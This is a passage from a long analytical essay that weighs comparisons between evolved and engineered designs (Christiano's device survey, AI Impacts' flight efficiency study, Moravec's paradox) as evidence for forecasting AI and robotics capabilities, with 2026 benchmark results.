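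The 12 percent measures the overlap between the principles preferred in engineering and in biology for the same kind of conflict, not the share of what organisms do that engineers can also do. Where improving one substance causes trouble with another, both tables list porous and composite materials, and each lists four principles that the other does not. Averaged over all 36 cells, the shared principles make up about 11 percent of those listed, close to the published figure. Lists of the same length picked at random from the 40 principles would overlap by about 6 percent, so the tables are slightly more alike than expected by chance. Bogatyrev and Bogatyreva, who worked on the study, also found all 40 principles somewhere in biology. Another team might classify the biological cases differently and get another number.

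Different solutions do not imply different difficulty, since two searches can take equally long and find different answers. But the result does make it less safe to assume that engineers cannot build what evolution failed to produce.

### Engineers who cannot start afresh

In *Spaces of the possible* (2014), Andreas Wagner and William Rosen argue that people exaggerate the contrast between biological and technological innovation. They list nine shared features, including trial and error, borrowing between separate lines, and independent origins of the same innovation. They explain these features by treating both processes as exploration of a space of possible designs. The obvious remaining differences are that engineers have foresight and that, as *Transition Processes in Technological Systems* notes, markets select among their products.

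Wagner and Karthik Raman found some support for the shared picture in programmable electronic circuits. Many different circuits computed the same function, and a series of small changes could turn one into another without losing that function along the way. In such a space, a search can often go around a valley of the kind Dawkins described. Erwin (2017), in *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution*, objects to treating innovation mainly as a search through an existing space, because evolution also creates new spaces. If Erwin is right, something may be missing today because something else has to come first. Technologies also depend on earlier ones, as radar did on radio.

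The biologist François Jacob drew the classic contrast between engineering and evolution in 1977. He wrote that an engineer works to a plan, uses materials prepared for the job and gets close to perfection, while evolution tinkers with whatever is at hand. In *Engineering and evolvability*, Calcott (2014) replies that this describes software engineering poorly. Programmers rarely start from scratch. They copy existing source code, modify it and generate a new program, much as an organism develops from copied and altered genes, and they often don't know what later versions will have to do. They also rewrite code without changing what the program does, to make the next change easier. Similarly, neutral mutations, which have no immediate effect on an organism, can make useful ones possible.

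Engineered systems can be as untidy as living ones. In *Engineering and Biology*, Calcott, Levy and colleagues (2015) cite two computer scientists who call the standard structure of software a "Big Ball of Mud". They also report that large projects planned in strict sequence, from requirements to testing, often failed, by some estimates more than half the time.

Missing intermediate forms can therefore be a problem for engineers too. A bank's payment system has to work after every update, just as every generation of an animal has to survive. But the bank can keep the old system running while programmers build and test a replacement, which a species cannot do. Calcott accepts that complete rewrites happen, though rarely, and he regards living cells' ability to organise themselves as a real difference from software. Jacob's contrast holds best for machines that engineers can build from scratch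 and test in private, such as aircraft.

### What an absence is worth as evidence

A task's absence from nature is evidence that it is hard only if hard tasks are more likely to be absent than easy ones. The same test applies to the complexity of the brain as evidence of difficulty. The difference in likelihood can be small, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for engineers and half are hard, and organisms would benefit from 40 percent of each kind. Half of those beneficial tasks need only materials and temperatures that life can manage, and for 70 percent of that half, bodies could grow and repair the necessary structures. That leaves 14 percent of the easy tasks and 14 percent of the hard ones. Of these, suppose evolution finds a workable path in the time available to 40 percent of the easy tasks but only 10 percent of the hard ones. Then 94.4 percent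 of all easy tasks and 98.6 percent of all hard ones would be absent from nature, so a task's absence would raise the probability that it is hard from 50 percent to only about 51 percent.

Organisms then perform 5.6 percent of all easy tasks and 1.4 percent of all hard ones. The chance that an absent task is hard is

0.986 / (0.986 + 0.944) = 51 percent,

barely above the 50 percent that the forecaster started with.

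| What the forecaster knows | Chance of absence if easy | Chance of absence if hard | Chance that the task is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No organism does it | 94.4% | 98.6% | 51% |
| No organism does it, and it needs 1,000 °C | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| No organism does it, though it would be useful and bodies could make and maintain it | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| The same, if evolution would find 95 percent of such easy tasks | 5% | 90% | 95% |
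| An organism does it | 94.4% | 98.6% | 20% |

With these numbers, a natural precedent is much stronger evidence than the lack of one, because evolved solutions are rare and absences are common. An absence becomes informative once the forecaster has ruled out reasons for it that don't apply to engineers. If difficulty for evolution were unrelated to difficulty for engineers, the 40 and 10 percent figures would be equal, and every figure in the last column would be 50 percent.

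LaBarbera's evidence suggests that most animals would gain little from wheels, so the absence of wheels is almost no evidence that they are hard to build. The absence of nitrogen fixation in plants is better evidence of difficulty. Plants need nitrogen, but no land plant can convert nitrogen from the air into a usable form by itself. Certain bacteria do this with proteins at ordinary temperatures, and beans and clover house such bacteria in their roots. Since the ability would be useful to plants and life has the materials for it, its absence suggests that it is hard to install in them. Biologists have also found this hard, after decades of trying to transfer the ability to cereals. Farmers got nitrogen another way, from ammonia fertiliser, which a German factory began making in 1913 by combining nitrogen and hydrogen at several hundred degrees and about 200 times atmospheric pressure.

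## How engineered devices measure up against living ones

Evolution and engineering have both produced ways to clean blood, capture sunlight and fly. If engineered devices usually fell short of living ones by about the same factor, a forecaster could apply that factor to artificial minds. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, looked for such a factor in an informal survey of devices, and AI Impacts made a more detailed study of flight.

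### Nine comparisons

Christiano's survey is undated, but it cites an August 2018 article, and Ajeya Cotra used it in her 2020 AI forecast. The survey rounds each gap to a power of ten.

| Engineered device | Living counterpart | Compared on | The device is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidney | Energy used | 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart | Heart | Energy used | 10 to 100 times worse |
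| Solar panel | Leaf | Share of sunlight captured | 10 times better |
| Solar panel | Water plant | Time to repay the energy spent on making it | 10,000 times worse |
| Works that turn electricity into liquefied gas | Liver storing sugar as fat | Time to repay the energy spent on making it | 100 times worse |
| Nvidia V100 chip | Brain | Operations per joule | 10 to 100 times worse |
| Nvidia V100 chip | Brain | Energy spent on making it | 10,000 times worse |
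| Light sensor | Eye | Performance for a given power | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
| Machines that move | Muscle | Energy used | 100 times worse |

Christiano concluded that devices typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as living things for the same performance, and that manufacturing costs differ by a further factor of 100 to 10,000. He found the gap surprisingly small and consistent, but Astral Codex Ten points out that the estimates span five orders of magnitude. In the six estimates that exclude manufacturing costs, the median gap is only about a factor of 60.

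Some entries are also rougher than they look. For energy storage, Christiano calculated that the gas works takes about 20,000 hours to offset the energy used to make it and the liver takes 12, a ratio of nearly 1,700, but the table lists 100. The movement entry is based on notes rather than a calculation. One note is that a 20-kilogram robot arm lifts 5 kilograms, while a 4-kilogram human arm lifts 20. The light sensor is a camera from 2003 that used ten times as much power as the eye and was a tenth as fast and a hundredth as precise, which multiplies to a factor of 10,000. Christiano thought this somewhat unfair to the camera, because the eye does not achieve its best figures everywhere at once and sees sharply only at the centre of its field of view.

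### The kidney in full

Christiano assumed that a dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts for about ten hours a week, or roughly 170 watts averaged over the whole week. The human body runs on about 80 watts and the kidneys make up about 0.5 percent of its weight, so he guessed that they use about half a watt. On those figures, the machine uses 340 times as much energy as the kidneys.

Kidneys, however, use far more energy than their weight suggests, because they constantly pump salts back into the blood. Their share of the body's resting energy is closer to 7 or 8 percent, or about 6 watts, which cuts the ratio to 28. But dialysis provides only about a tenth of the cleaning that healthy kidneys do, so the machine uses about 280 times as much energy for the same amount of cleaning. This is close to Christiano's answer because the two errors in it nearly cancel.

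To estimate the cost of manufacture, Christiano divided the $15,000 price of a dialysis machine among 15 patients, or $1,000 each. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, $1,000 buys 20,000 kilowatt-hours. A 150-gram kidney contains about 0.26 kilowatt-hours of food energy if it resembles liver, so each patient's share of the machine is equivalent to about 77,000 times as much energy. Christiano thought the true ratio was closer to 10,000, because the price includes patents and licences and the industry is not known for keeping costs down. Fifteen patients at ten hours a week each would leave only 18 hours a week for cleaning and repairs, so in practice fewer people share a machine.

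An engineered device may use more energy than its living counterpart only because nobody needed to make it more efficient. At 170 watts, a patient's dialysis uses about 1,500 kilowatt-hours a year. That electricity costs $75 at Christiano's price, while the treatment costs tens of thousands of dollars a year in the United States. Makers of heart pumps have a much stronger reason to save energy, because their patients carry the batteries. Implanted pumps that take over most of the work of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, now run on about 5 watts, compared with about 7 for a living heart. However, the pumps can cause blood clots and need a power cable through the skin.

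### Prices turned into energy

Christiano converted prices into energy throughout the survey, though he warned that this might make evolution look up to ten times better than it is. A price covers wages, research and profit as well as energy. If electricity became half as expensive, the method would also make every device appear to take twice as much energy to make, even if manufacturing had not changed.

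Solar panels allow a check on estimating energy use from cost, because researchers have also added up the energy that goes into making them. Christiano assumed that a large solar plant costs $1 per watt of capacity, and that $1 buys 20 kilowatt-hours. Each watt of capacity must run at full power for 20,000 hours to produce that much energy, which takes 4,000 days with five hours of strong sun a day. By 2024 the average cost worldwide had fallen to about $0.70 per watt, which shortens the time to 2,800 days. Adding up the energy directly gives a payback time of only about one year.

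He compared the 4,000 days with half a day for the fastest-growing water plants to double in size, but even the fastest duckweeds take a little over a day. If the panel takes a year and the duckweed 29 hours, the panel takes about 300 times as long, compared with 8,000 times in the survey.

Solar panels still convert sunlight more efficiently than plants. New panels turn more than 20 percent of it into electricity, while crops typically store about 1 percent as plant matter. But leaves are much lighter. A panel weighs around 11 kilograms per square metre and a rice leaf 20 to 50 grams, so the leaf is several hundred times lighter for the same area. Christiano put the difference at about 50 times, but he assumed that a standard panel covers ten square metres, when it covers about 1.6.

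The conversion distorts the brain's side as well. Christiano compared the food energy in 1.4 kilograms of brain tissue, about 2 kilowatt-hours, with the price of twenty V100 chips, which converts to 1.2 million kilowatt-hours. But a newborn's brain cannot do an adult's work, and running a brain at 20 watts for twenty years of development takes about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. Including that energy reduces the gap from a factor of 600,000 to about 340, though a fair comparison would then also include the energy used to train an AI system.

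### Chips and brains in 2026

Christiano compared the energy efficiency of a V100 GPU with that of a brain. He assumed that the GPU performs 50 trillion operations per second on 300 watts and that the brain performs 1,000 trillion on 20 watts, which would make the brain 300 times as efficient. He lowered this estimate to between 10 and 100 times, partly because brains probably need less precise arithmetic and partly because 1,000 trillion might be too high.

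Chips have improved a great deal since. Nvidia's H100 reaches 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second on 700 watts, and its 2024 B200 reaches about 4,500 trillion on 1,000 watts. How they compare with a brain depends mostly on the brain's speed, which a report Cotra relied on put anywhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second.

| Assumed speed of the brain | V100, as Christiano counted it | H100 | B200 |
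|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ per second | 3 times worse | 6 times better | 9 times better |
| 10¹⁵ per second | 300 times worse | 18 times worse | 11 times worse |
| 10¹⁷ per second | 30,000 times worse | 1,800 times worse | 1,100 times worse |

The table somewhat overstates the improvement because the newer figures are theoretical peaks, which real programs seldom reach, while Christiano's figure for the V100 was well below its peak.

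Researchers disagree about whether living or engineered devices are ahead, largely because they count different things. *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) describes an efficiency gap of "many orders of magnitude" in the brain's favour. It attributes this to the brain's short wiring and to neurons using energy mainly when they fire, whereas a digital chip runs to a clock and multiplies numbers even when most of them are zero. *Natural Intelligence* (2025) uses a broader measure, counting the chemical operations inside every cell. By that measure, one person has more processing power than all the world's data centres, but most of it is used to keep the cells alive.

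*More than MACs* (2025) objects that comparing a chip's hundreds of watts with the brain's 20 ignores how much work each does. Language models and people now do some of the same jobs, so their energy use per job can be compared. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours. A brain uses that much in 43 seconds, and few people could write a useful answer in that time. Long reasoning tasks take far more energy, and Google's figure leaves out training.

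Comparing efficiency on a narrow enough task gives absurd results. A person who needs five seconds to multiply two two-digit numbers uses about 100 joules of brain energy. An H100 can do more than a trillion such multiplications per joule, which makes it over a hundred trillion times as efficient at this task, but this does not mean that engineers have surpassed the brain as a whole by fourteen orders of magnitude.

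Multiplication is missing from Christiano's survey because he started from things that bodies do well. Some of the tasks where living things most outperform engineered devices are probably missing too. He noted that an artificial organ a hundred times less efficient than the real one would often be useless as an implant, so nobody has tried to make one. He also left out most of what the liver does because biologists could not describe it well enough for anyone to copy. He wanted a more representative sample but found it hard to say what it should represent.

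### Two animals and ten machines

Flight looks easier to measure. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares the monarch butterfly and the wandering albatross with flying machines by distance traveled per unit of energy, and by that distance multiplied by mass. The last row below corrects the published score of the Zephyr S, an unpiloted solar aircraft made by Airbus.

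| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065 to 0.36 | 100,000 to 600,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 1.4 to 3.0 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer, 1903 | 0.022 to 0.061 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| *Gossamer Albatross*, pedal-powered | 0.19 to 0.46 | 2 to 4.6 |
| *Spirit of Butts' Farm*, a model aircraft that crossed the Atlantic | 0.086 to 0.16 | 32 |
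| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39 to 0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Zephyr S, as published | 111.7 | 1,490 |
| Zephyr S, counting one battery charge a day | 1.8 | 24 |

In 2020 the albatross led on the first measure, scoring between 1.7 and 7.7 times as high as the 747, the best machine then in the study. The butterfly led on the second by a factor of thousands. *Flights of wonder*, a post by the study's editor, said "Evolution mostly won." After AI Impacts added the Zephyr in October 2022, a machine led on the first measure by a factor of fifty, and the butterfly's lead on the second shrank to a factor of about two hundred.

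### How the solar aircraft won

AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) miscalculates the Zephyr's score by dividing the 56,000 kilometres of one flight by the energy in a single full battery (24 kilograms at 435 watt-hours per kilogram, or 37,600 kilojoules). The aircraft recharged from the sun every day, so by this method one that stayed up twice as long would look twice as efficient. The page also gives the length of the flight as 26 days, which was the previous record. According to the US Army report in the page's own footnote, the aircraft flew for 1,500 hours, or about 62 days.

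If the battery filled once a day, the Zephyr used about 62 times as much energy as AI Impacts counted, and its score on the first measure falls to 1.8, within the albatross's range. Even that score is generous, because such aircraft also run their motors directly from the solar cells, according to *General Design Considerations for Solar-Electric High-Altitude Long-Endurance Aircraft* (2024). If the Zephyr used as much energy this way as it drew from its battery, it would score about 0.9, close to the best figure for the 747. On the second measure, the Zephyr falls behind the model aircraft, and the butterfly again leads by 3,000 to 20,000 times.

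The physics of flight could have exposed the mistake. In steady level flight, an aircraft's lift equals its weight, and its drag is the weight divided by the lift-to-drag ratio, L/D. The energy needed is drag times distance, divided by the share η of the energy supply that ends up pushing the aircraft forward. The first measure therefore equals

mass × distance / energy = η (L/D) / g,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For an airliner with an L/D of about 17 and an η of about 0.35, this gives 0.6, which matches the 747. A score of 111.7 would need an L/D of at least 1,100, whereas the best gliders reach about 70.

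The albatross's score is suspicious for a similar reason. It has an L/D of about 20, and its muscles turn roughly a fifth of its food energy into work, so in still air it should score about 0.4, roughly the same as the airliner. The study gives it five times that because the bird takes energy from the wind, which AI Impacts did not count. *Differential impacts of wind and waves on albatross flight performance* (Maywar, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) notes how strongly moving air and water affect the energy an animal uses to travel.

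### A measure that rewards being small

The second measure, η (L/D) / mg, divides the formula by weight, so a lighter flyer scores higher even if its wings and muscles are no better. A 747 weighs about half a billion times as much as a monarch butterfly. It scores about three times as high as the butterfly before dividing by weight, and about 170 million times lower after.

The butterfly also uses the wind. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020) assumes that it soars between 50 and 85 percent of the time, but describes its inputs as very rough, including a figure for the energy used in flapping that comes from another species. According to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Tactics and Vectors 98/99*, flapping uses about 24 to 31 times as much energy as gliding. A monarch that flapped slowly all the way would still travel about 143,000 metres per kilojoule, thousands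 of times as far as the model aircraft, because it weighs only 0.6 grams.

Very small drones would be a fairer comparison, but AI Impacts found no data on them. In the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Undulating flight saves Monarchs energy, says award-winning study with drone implications*, a researcher who wants to build a drone that flies as long as a migrating monarch says that even the best drones cannot match the butterfly's range of up to 3,000 kilometres. The monarch can cross a continent on very little fuel but cannot carry a letter, so whether it is the better flyer depends on the job.

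Neither animals nor aircraft are optimised for either measure, as AI Impacts acknowledges. An albatross also has to catch squid and raise chicks, even if that makes it less efficient, and airlines want to move passengers quickly and cheaply. Animals would do better on some other measures. *Biological Engineering* (2025) notes that fixed-wing aircraft still hover and manoeuvre poorly compared with animals, and that engineers often cannot match the self-healing of living materials. But no animal comes close to an airliner in top speed or payload.

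These figures support Kokotajlo's point that aircraft can be useful without matching a bird's efficiency. The Wright Flyer's average score was about a fiftieth of the albatross's. The Vickers Vimy, the type of aircraft that crossed the Atlantic in 1919, was about a thirteenth as efficient as the bird. Fuel was cheap enough, and the crossing valuable enough, that the Vimy's inefficiency hardly mattered.

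### Muscles, metal and rope

Engineers and organisms also achieve similar results by such different means that a single measure often cannot compare them fairly. The biologist Steven Vogel compared their designs in his book *Cats' Paws and Catapults*. According to The Irish Times' *A natural challenge to human designs*, Vogel listed wheels with axles, metals and long ropes made of short fibres among the basic human inventions that are absent from nature or have only faint precursors there. Pulling harder on a rope makes its twisted fibres grip each other more tightly, so fibres much shorter than the rope can carry the load.

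Metals are useful partly because they bend and stay bent, so a manufacturer can make a sheet first and press it into shape later. Bone and wood are composites, which an organism has to make and shape at the same time. This lets a living structure grow while in use.

Engines differ even more. Most human-built engines exploit the difference between a hot place and a cold one, and the largest share of heat that any such engine can turn into work is

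1 − T(cold) / T(hot),

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. Between 35 and 37 °C, about the range inside a body, the limit is 0.6 percent. Muscles reach 20 percent or more because they turn chemical energy into work directly, without using heat as an intermediate step. An engine running between 1,500 °C and room temperature has a limit of about 83 percent.

The Irish Times article adds that organisms constantly break down and replace their own material, while machines wear out. This replacement uses energy every day, and a comparison of running costs counts that energy against the organism without accounting for the benefit of the repairs. Christiano's figure for a dialysis machine similarly leaves out the technicians who maintain it.

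### One gap for every technology?

Cotra used Christiano's survey despite these problems. According to Astral Codex Ten, she assumed that AI would need ten times as many operations per second as a brain, partly because natural systems usually outperform engineered ones. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* reports that the same consideration made her doubt that one human lifetime's computation would be enough to train such a system. At the growth rates she assumed, each tenfold increase in the computation needed for training delays her forecast date for such a system by two or three years.

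In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, an online discussion of such forecasts, one commenter calls this style of reasoning "kind of a crazy argument in some absolute sense" but defends it as the best available. The commenter suggests it might be justified if evolution and engineers are both far from the best possible designs. The quality of their designs may then depend mainly on how thoroughly each has searched, whatever the field. If so, the gap between natural and engineered designs should be about the same for every technology at a given date, and should close at about the same rate.

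The figures for flight and chips do not fit that prediction. The albatross's lead fell from about 50-fold over the Wright Flyer to under fourfold over the 747-400, which entered service in 1989. That is a little over one order of magnitude in 86 years. Christiano estimated that chips gained about three orders of magnitude on the brain between 2000 and the release of the V100 in 2017, which is more than ten times as fast. The theory's own condition may explain the difference, because long-distance flight is not far from its limits, while chips had much more room to improve. Even a glider with an L/D of 70 and no energy losses would score only about 7, roughly three times the albatross's score.

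Two technologies are too few to answer the question, and AI Impacts planned to study more than thirty. It wanted to know whether progress speeds up or slows down around the time engineers match nature's performance, and how much energy and material the first device to do so uses. AI Impacts says the project is still in progress and has no results, and flight appears to be the only case it has completed. The main flight page, last revised in November 2022, does not date the machines it compares.

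## Whether abilities that evolved earlier are harder to build

Animals have been able to see for more than 500 million years, while people have done algebra for only a few thousand. Some AI researchers therefore expect algebra to be easy to build into machines and sight to be hard, because they judge an ability's difficulty by how long it evolved. If they are right, a forecaster could list human abilities by age and expect engineers to reproduce the newest ones first.

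### Moravec's paradox and Brooks's timeline

In the 1970s, Hans Moravec argued that engineers could match what evolution had produced. His 1988 book *Mind Children* gave the best-known version of the idea that abilities that evolved earlier are harder to build. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, by Princeton University computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in AI as Normal Technology, quotes the main passages. Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. He thought the sensory and motor parts of the brain held a billion years of experience of the world, whereas abstract thought was "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". In his view, reasoning only seems hard because people are not yet good at it. The contrast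 he described is now called Moravec's paradox.

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), the roboticist Rodney Brooks based his argument on when living things appeared. The last column of the table scales his timeline to a single year.

| Event | Brooks's date | On a one-year calendar |
|---|---|---|
| First single cells | 3.5 billion years ago | 1 January |
| Photosynthetic plants | 2.5 billion years ago | 15 April |
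| Fish and other vertebrates | 550 million years ago | 4 November |
| Mammals | 250 million years ago | 5 December |
| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million years ago | 31 December, 5.45 pm |
| Agriculture | 19,000 years ago | Three minutes before midnight |
| Writing | Under 5,000 years ago | 45 seconds before midnight |

Some of these figures are outdated (most archaeologists put the start of farming nearer 12,000 years ago), but corrections would hardly change the proportions. Brooks concluded that language, reason and expert knowledge are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". By that essence he meant moving around and sensing the surroundings well enough to survive and reproduce. He thought this part was much harder because it had taken most of evolutionary time.

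The timeline exaggerates how much longer evolution spent on sensing and moving than on distinctively human abilities. On Brooks's dates, 84 percent of the time since the first cells had passed before the first vertebrates appeared. Evolution spent much of that period on the chemistry of cells, and further progress may have been delayed for some of it by a lack of oxygen, so its length is weak evidence of how hard it is to build a leg or an eye. Even if we count only from the first vertebrates, evolution has had 220 times as long to work on sensing and moving as humans have existed.

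Reason may also have evolved quickly because it built on abilities that apes already had. Its late and rapid appearance suggests that apes needed little change to develop it, but it could still be hard to build in a machine that lacks those abilities.

Brooks considered whether the same dates might instead show that evolution sped up once it had symbols, in which case AI researchers could skip the slow part and start with symbols. He rejected this because mobile robots that relied on symbols performed worse than robots like his own, which linked sensors closely to movement. Two of his robots, toy cars called Tom and Jerry, could avoid obstacles and follow moving things with a program that fitted on a chip of 256 logic gates. Simple sensing and moving took almost no computing, so the task Brooks called much harder must be sensing and moving as well as an animal does.

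### Three explanations

Old abilities may be hard to match because evolution has had longer to improve them. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argues that age matters only if selection for the ability was also strong and there was room to improve. For example, basic communication is old, yet computers exchange data far faster than people do. Erdil explains this by arguing that an animal gains little from communicating well when the rest of its species communicates badly. This explanation is plausible but hard to check, because nobody has measured how strongly selection acted on communication.

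Erdil also points out that the human genome is far too small to specify every connection in the brain. A brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take 100 terabytes to describe at one byte each. The genome has about 3 billion letters, or about 0.75 gigabytes at two bits per letter (Erdil gives 0.4). Evolution could have shaped the brain's layout, its way of learning and some instincts. But Moravec's "billion years of experience" cannot be a detailed record of how the world works, and people have to learn most of that after they are born.

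Another possibility is that seeing and moving are complicated tasks, regardless of how long evolution has worked on them. Moravec also believed this, and guessed that the old parts of the brain might have a million times the effective computing power of the conscious part. If so, faster computers should help robots see and move. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) compared the best robots of the time to simple invertebrates and expected a thousandfold increase in computing power to make reptile-like senses and movement possible within a decade.

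Age and complexity give different predictions about how hard it is to build abilities that are old but simple. Living things could tell light from dark long before any of them had eyes. Someone judging by age alone would wrongly expect this ability to be hard to build, since a sensor that costs a few cents can do the same thing.

People may also not notice how much effort seeing and moving take. According to the encyclopedia entry *Moravec's paradox*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky emphasised that the hardest human skills to reverse engineer are those below conscious awareness. This explains why people are surprised when a robot can't pick up a cup, but it doesn't explain why the robot fails.

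Erdil suggests that the surprise arises because people judge a task's difficulty by how much individuals differ at it. Almost everyone can walk, but one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, so mathematics seems harder. He proposes using the gap between average and top performers, after equal training, as a rough guide to what AI will automate first. In December 2024 he forecast that AI would take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, and some art and management before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

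### Mathematics, perception and movement in 2026

The mathematics part of Erdil's forecast soon looked good. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

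*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) examines elementary mistakes that leading models still make. The test has 544 questions in 136 groups of four similar ones. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The team kept an original question only if at least one of five AI models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and at least three of four people had solved it with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. They then gave every question to each of 18 models six times.

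The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. The people had averaged 90.8 percent on the original question from each group, so the best models did better than a typical person even on a test built from AI mistakes. But the models' average chance of answering every question in a group correctly on all four tries, 16 answers in total, was 85.8 percent. Even a model with an independent 1 percent chance of error on each answer would get all 16 right only 85 percent of the time.

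Visual perception errors made up 73 percent of wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. The 73 percent figure is less striking given that 58 percent of the questions came with images and the team had picked questions that models got wrong.

Comparing people with models gives better support for Moravec. On the team's original 315 questions, people did worst on mathematics and rule-following (76 percent) and best on vision (84 percent). The 18 models, which answered only the questions that remained after the selection, did best on mathematics and rule-following (98 percent) and worst on vision (83 percent). Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. More reasoning time also helped much less with vision. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, it raised the chance of 16 correct answers by 42 percentage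 points on mathematics and rule-following but only 3 on vision.

Even so, vision is improving fast. On vision questions, that chance rose from 73.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to 90.2 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November.

For movement, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then tried each task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 runs, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

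Evolutionary age does not predict well which tasks were hard for the robot. Animals walked on land hundreds of millions of years before primates had grasping hands, yet walking was easier for the robot than handling dishes. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation run, and GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a toy piano and adding on an abacus. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 runs, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

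However, a language model that makes a robot walk may not control the robot's legs directly. Anthropic found in July that models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a separately trained controller. In such a system, the controller provides much of the motor skill, which is the ability that evolved earlier.

Google DeepMind reported a higher success rate for a much narrower job. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a humanoid robot used the model in trials on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bins in the required order and put them into containers, with 96 percent success. A second model tracked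 the overall job. DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts or the speed. If the 96 percent refers to single brackets and failures are independent, the robot would get 25 in a row right only 36 percent of the time.

Robots are improving quickly too. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that evaluates robot-control systems, finds no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, but then the leader's odds rose 21-fold in three months. But on the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best language model finishes one in ten, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computing.

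General-purpose language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of systems designed only for robots. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra, which had greatly improved at spatial reasoning, used a cheap robot arm to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. These results give some support to the reading Brooks rejected, because the models learned a great deal from text before they controlled robots. But they are not the kind of symbol system he criticised, and Playground believes that AI companies have also trained them specifically for robotics.

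Language models are still weak at handling objects. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that in a simulated test, four language models beat specialised robot controllers at following instructions and understanding space, but lost to one of them at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a pot but gripped it badly until it received a written hint to hold the handles.

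### Data and feedback as a rival explanation

Language fits the rule that older abilities are harder to build when it is compared with movement, but not when it is compared with vision. Erdil counts language in favour of Moravec because fluent chatbots came before capable robots. But eyes are far older than speech, which is perhaps a few hundred thousand years old, and machines learned to recognise objects in photographs about a decade before they could hold a fluent conversation on almost any subject, in the early 2020s.

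The order may depend more on how many examples a machine can learn from and how quickly its output can be checked. Narayanan points out that a chess program can get immediate and accurate feedback on its play, but nobody can give an AI such feedback on millions of legal arguments. Erdil also expects earlier automation where AI can train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

The availability of training data and quick feedback explains several of the results at least as well as age does. Lean checks immediately whether a step in a proof is valid, so a system can try a huge number of steps without waiting for a mathematician. The internet supplied vast amounts of text and pictures. By contrast, few people have recorded the forces and finger movements they use to load a dishwasher, and practice on a real robot is slow and can break things. A robot can practise walking in simulation,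 where the computer can easily detect a fall. Cloth is harder to simulate, which may be one reason the laundry task went so badly.

Someone who had tried to think of tasks beyond current robots told Scientific American that they had "wildly underestimated" the robots. The interviewee had expected inserting a key or spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but robots with only cameras learned to do both from more demonstrations. A person typically gives these demonstrations by guiding the robot through a task hundreds of times.

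Computer vision had a similar breakthrough around 2012. Narayanan notes that most of the scientific ideas behind it dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared, but that researchers had only recently begun to run them on graphics chips. The breakthrough therefore followed an increase in available computing, which is unrelated to how long ago vision evolved.

The effect of an ability's age is hard to separate from the effect of available data, because people seldom write down how they use their oldest abilities, such as holding a cup. Old abilities may therefore be hard for machines mainly because there are few records to learn from. Legal argument would be a useful test. It is well documented, and its recent origin suggests that it should be easy for machines, but it is also hard to check, and the resulting lack of feedback suggests that it should be difficult. Researchers would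 first have to agree on what counts as success.

Narayanan doubts that reasoning is easy for machines, and in January 2026 he called superhuman AI reasoning a myth. The Riemann proof is strong evidence against that as a general claim. However, he distinguishes closed domains with fixed rules, such as chess, from open ones, such as law, and a proof that a computer can check is closer to chess.

### What a fair test would need

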